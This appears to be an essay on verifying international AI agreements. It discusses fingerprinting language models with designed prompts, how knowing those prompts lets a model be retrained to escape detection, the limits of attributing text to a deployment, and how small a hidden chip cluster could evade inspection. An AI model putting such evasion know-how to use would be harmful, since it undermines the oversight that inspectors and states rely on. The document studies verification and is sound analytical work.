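*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses specially designed prompts that make a model prefer one word of a pair, then checks whether a suspect model has the same preferences. In the researchers' tests, someone who knew the exact prompts and word pairs could escape detection completely by retraining the model to prefer the other words, but someone who knew only the general method could hide almost none of the suspect models. An inspector would therefore have to keep the prompts secret.

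A newer method, *AdaptPrint* (2026), generates further questions from the suspect model's earlier answers instead of using a fixed list, and reports better results than earlier methods across different instructions and settings. *SetPrint* (2026) measures how answers change across a set of questions. It scored highest among the methods it compared that also need no training and use only a model's answers.

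*SetPrint* still describes identifying a model from its text alone as challenging. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains that a model's answers vary by chance, which makes these methods less reliable than examining the weights.

All these tests require querying the suspect model. An inspector can query a public chatbot but not a copy on a closed government network. For that copy, the inspector would have only stray pieces of text, probably without the prompts or settings that produced them.

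Even a certain match between a text and a model would not establish where the model ran. Text from GPT-6 Astra might come from an approved customer or through a relay. An automated inspector could search the developer's sealed logs for the same passage, and if it found it, the text probably came from the official service. If it found nothing, a copy might be running elsewhere, but it's also possible that somebody edited the text, the customer had Zero Data Retention, or another developer trained its own model on Astra's answers.

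The IAEA faced a similar problem in Iran. In 2003, its inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had not declared making. Later analysis supported Iran's explanation that most of it had arrived on imported second-hand equipment, apparently from Pakistan. The laboratories had identified the material correctly, but that did not establish who had made it.

### How many people and chips a secret needs

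Baker and colleagues are optimistic about detecting large violations because evading one layer of verification can involve people who might reveal the attempt through another. A state that wanted to disable the security features in its chips would need specialists to find a weakness, and perhaps factory staff to change the design. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, at least one would do so 88% of the time. Harack and colleagues think states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort.

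A sceptic would reply that a careful state needs only ten vetted people and 100 chips that never entered the inventory to run copies outside the declared sites. If each of the three methods then had an independent 5% chance of detecting the copies, together they would have about a 14% chance. The chance is lower if the methods tend to fail together, as whistleblower programmes, interviews and human sources do when the same ten people stay loyal.

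Much of this disagreement is about the size of the hidden deployment. A cluster of 10,000 chips would draw about 12 megawatts and need suppliers, builders and maintenance staff. The state could divide it between two sites small enough to escape notice from outside, but it would still have to explain 10,000 missing chips and keep many more people quiet. The optimistic view is convincing at that scale. For 100 chips the sceptic is probably right, and Baker and colleagues largely concede this by acknowledging that sensors and staff-based methods are limited for small deployments.

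Whether states could accept that gap depends on how much damage a hidden copy could do. Harack and colleagues report that the great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification system partly because they thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. For chemical weapons, states waited decades until they had worked out how to verify compliance.

The gap will also grow as the technology improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of about three each year. If the computing needed to run such a model fell at the same pace, work that takes 100 chips today would take about 11 in two years.
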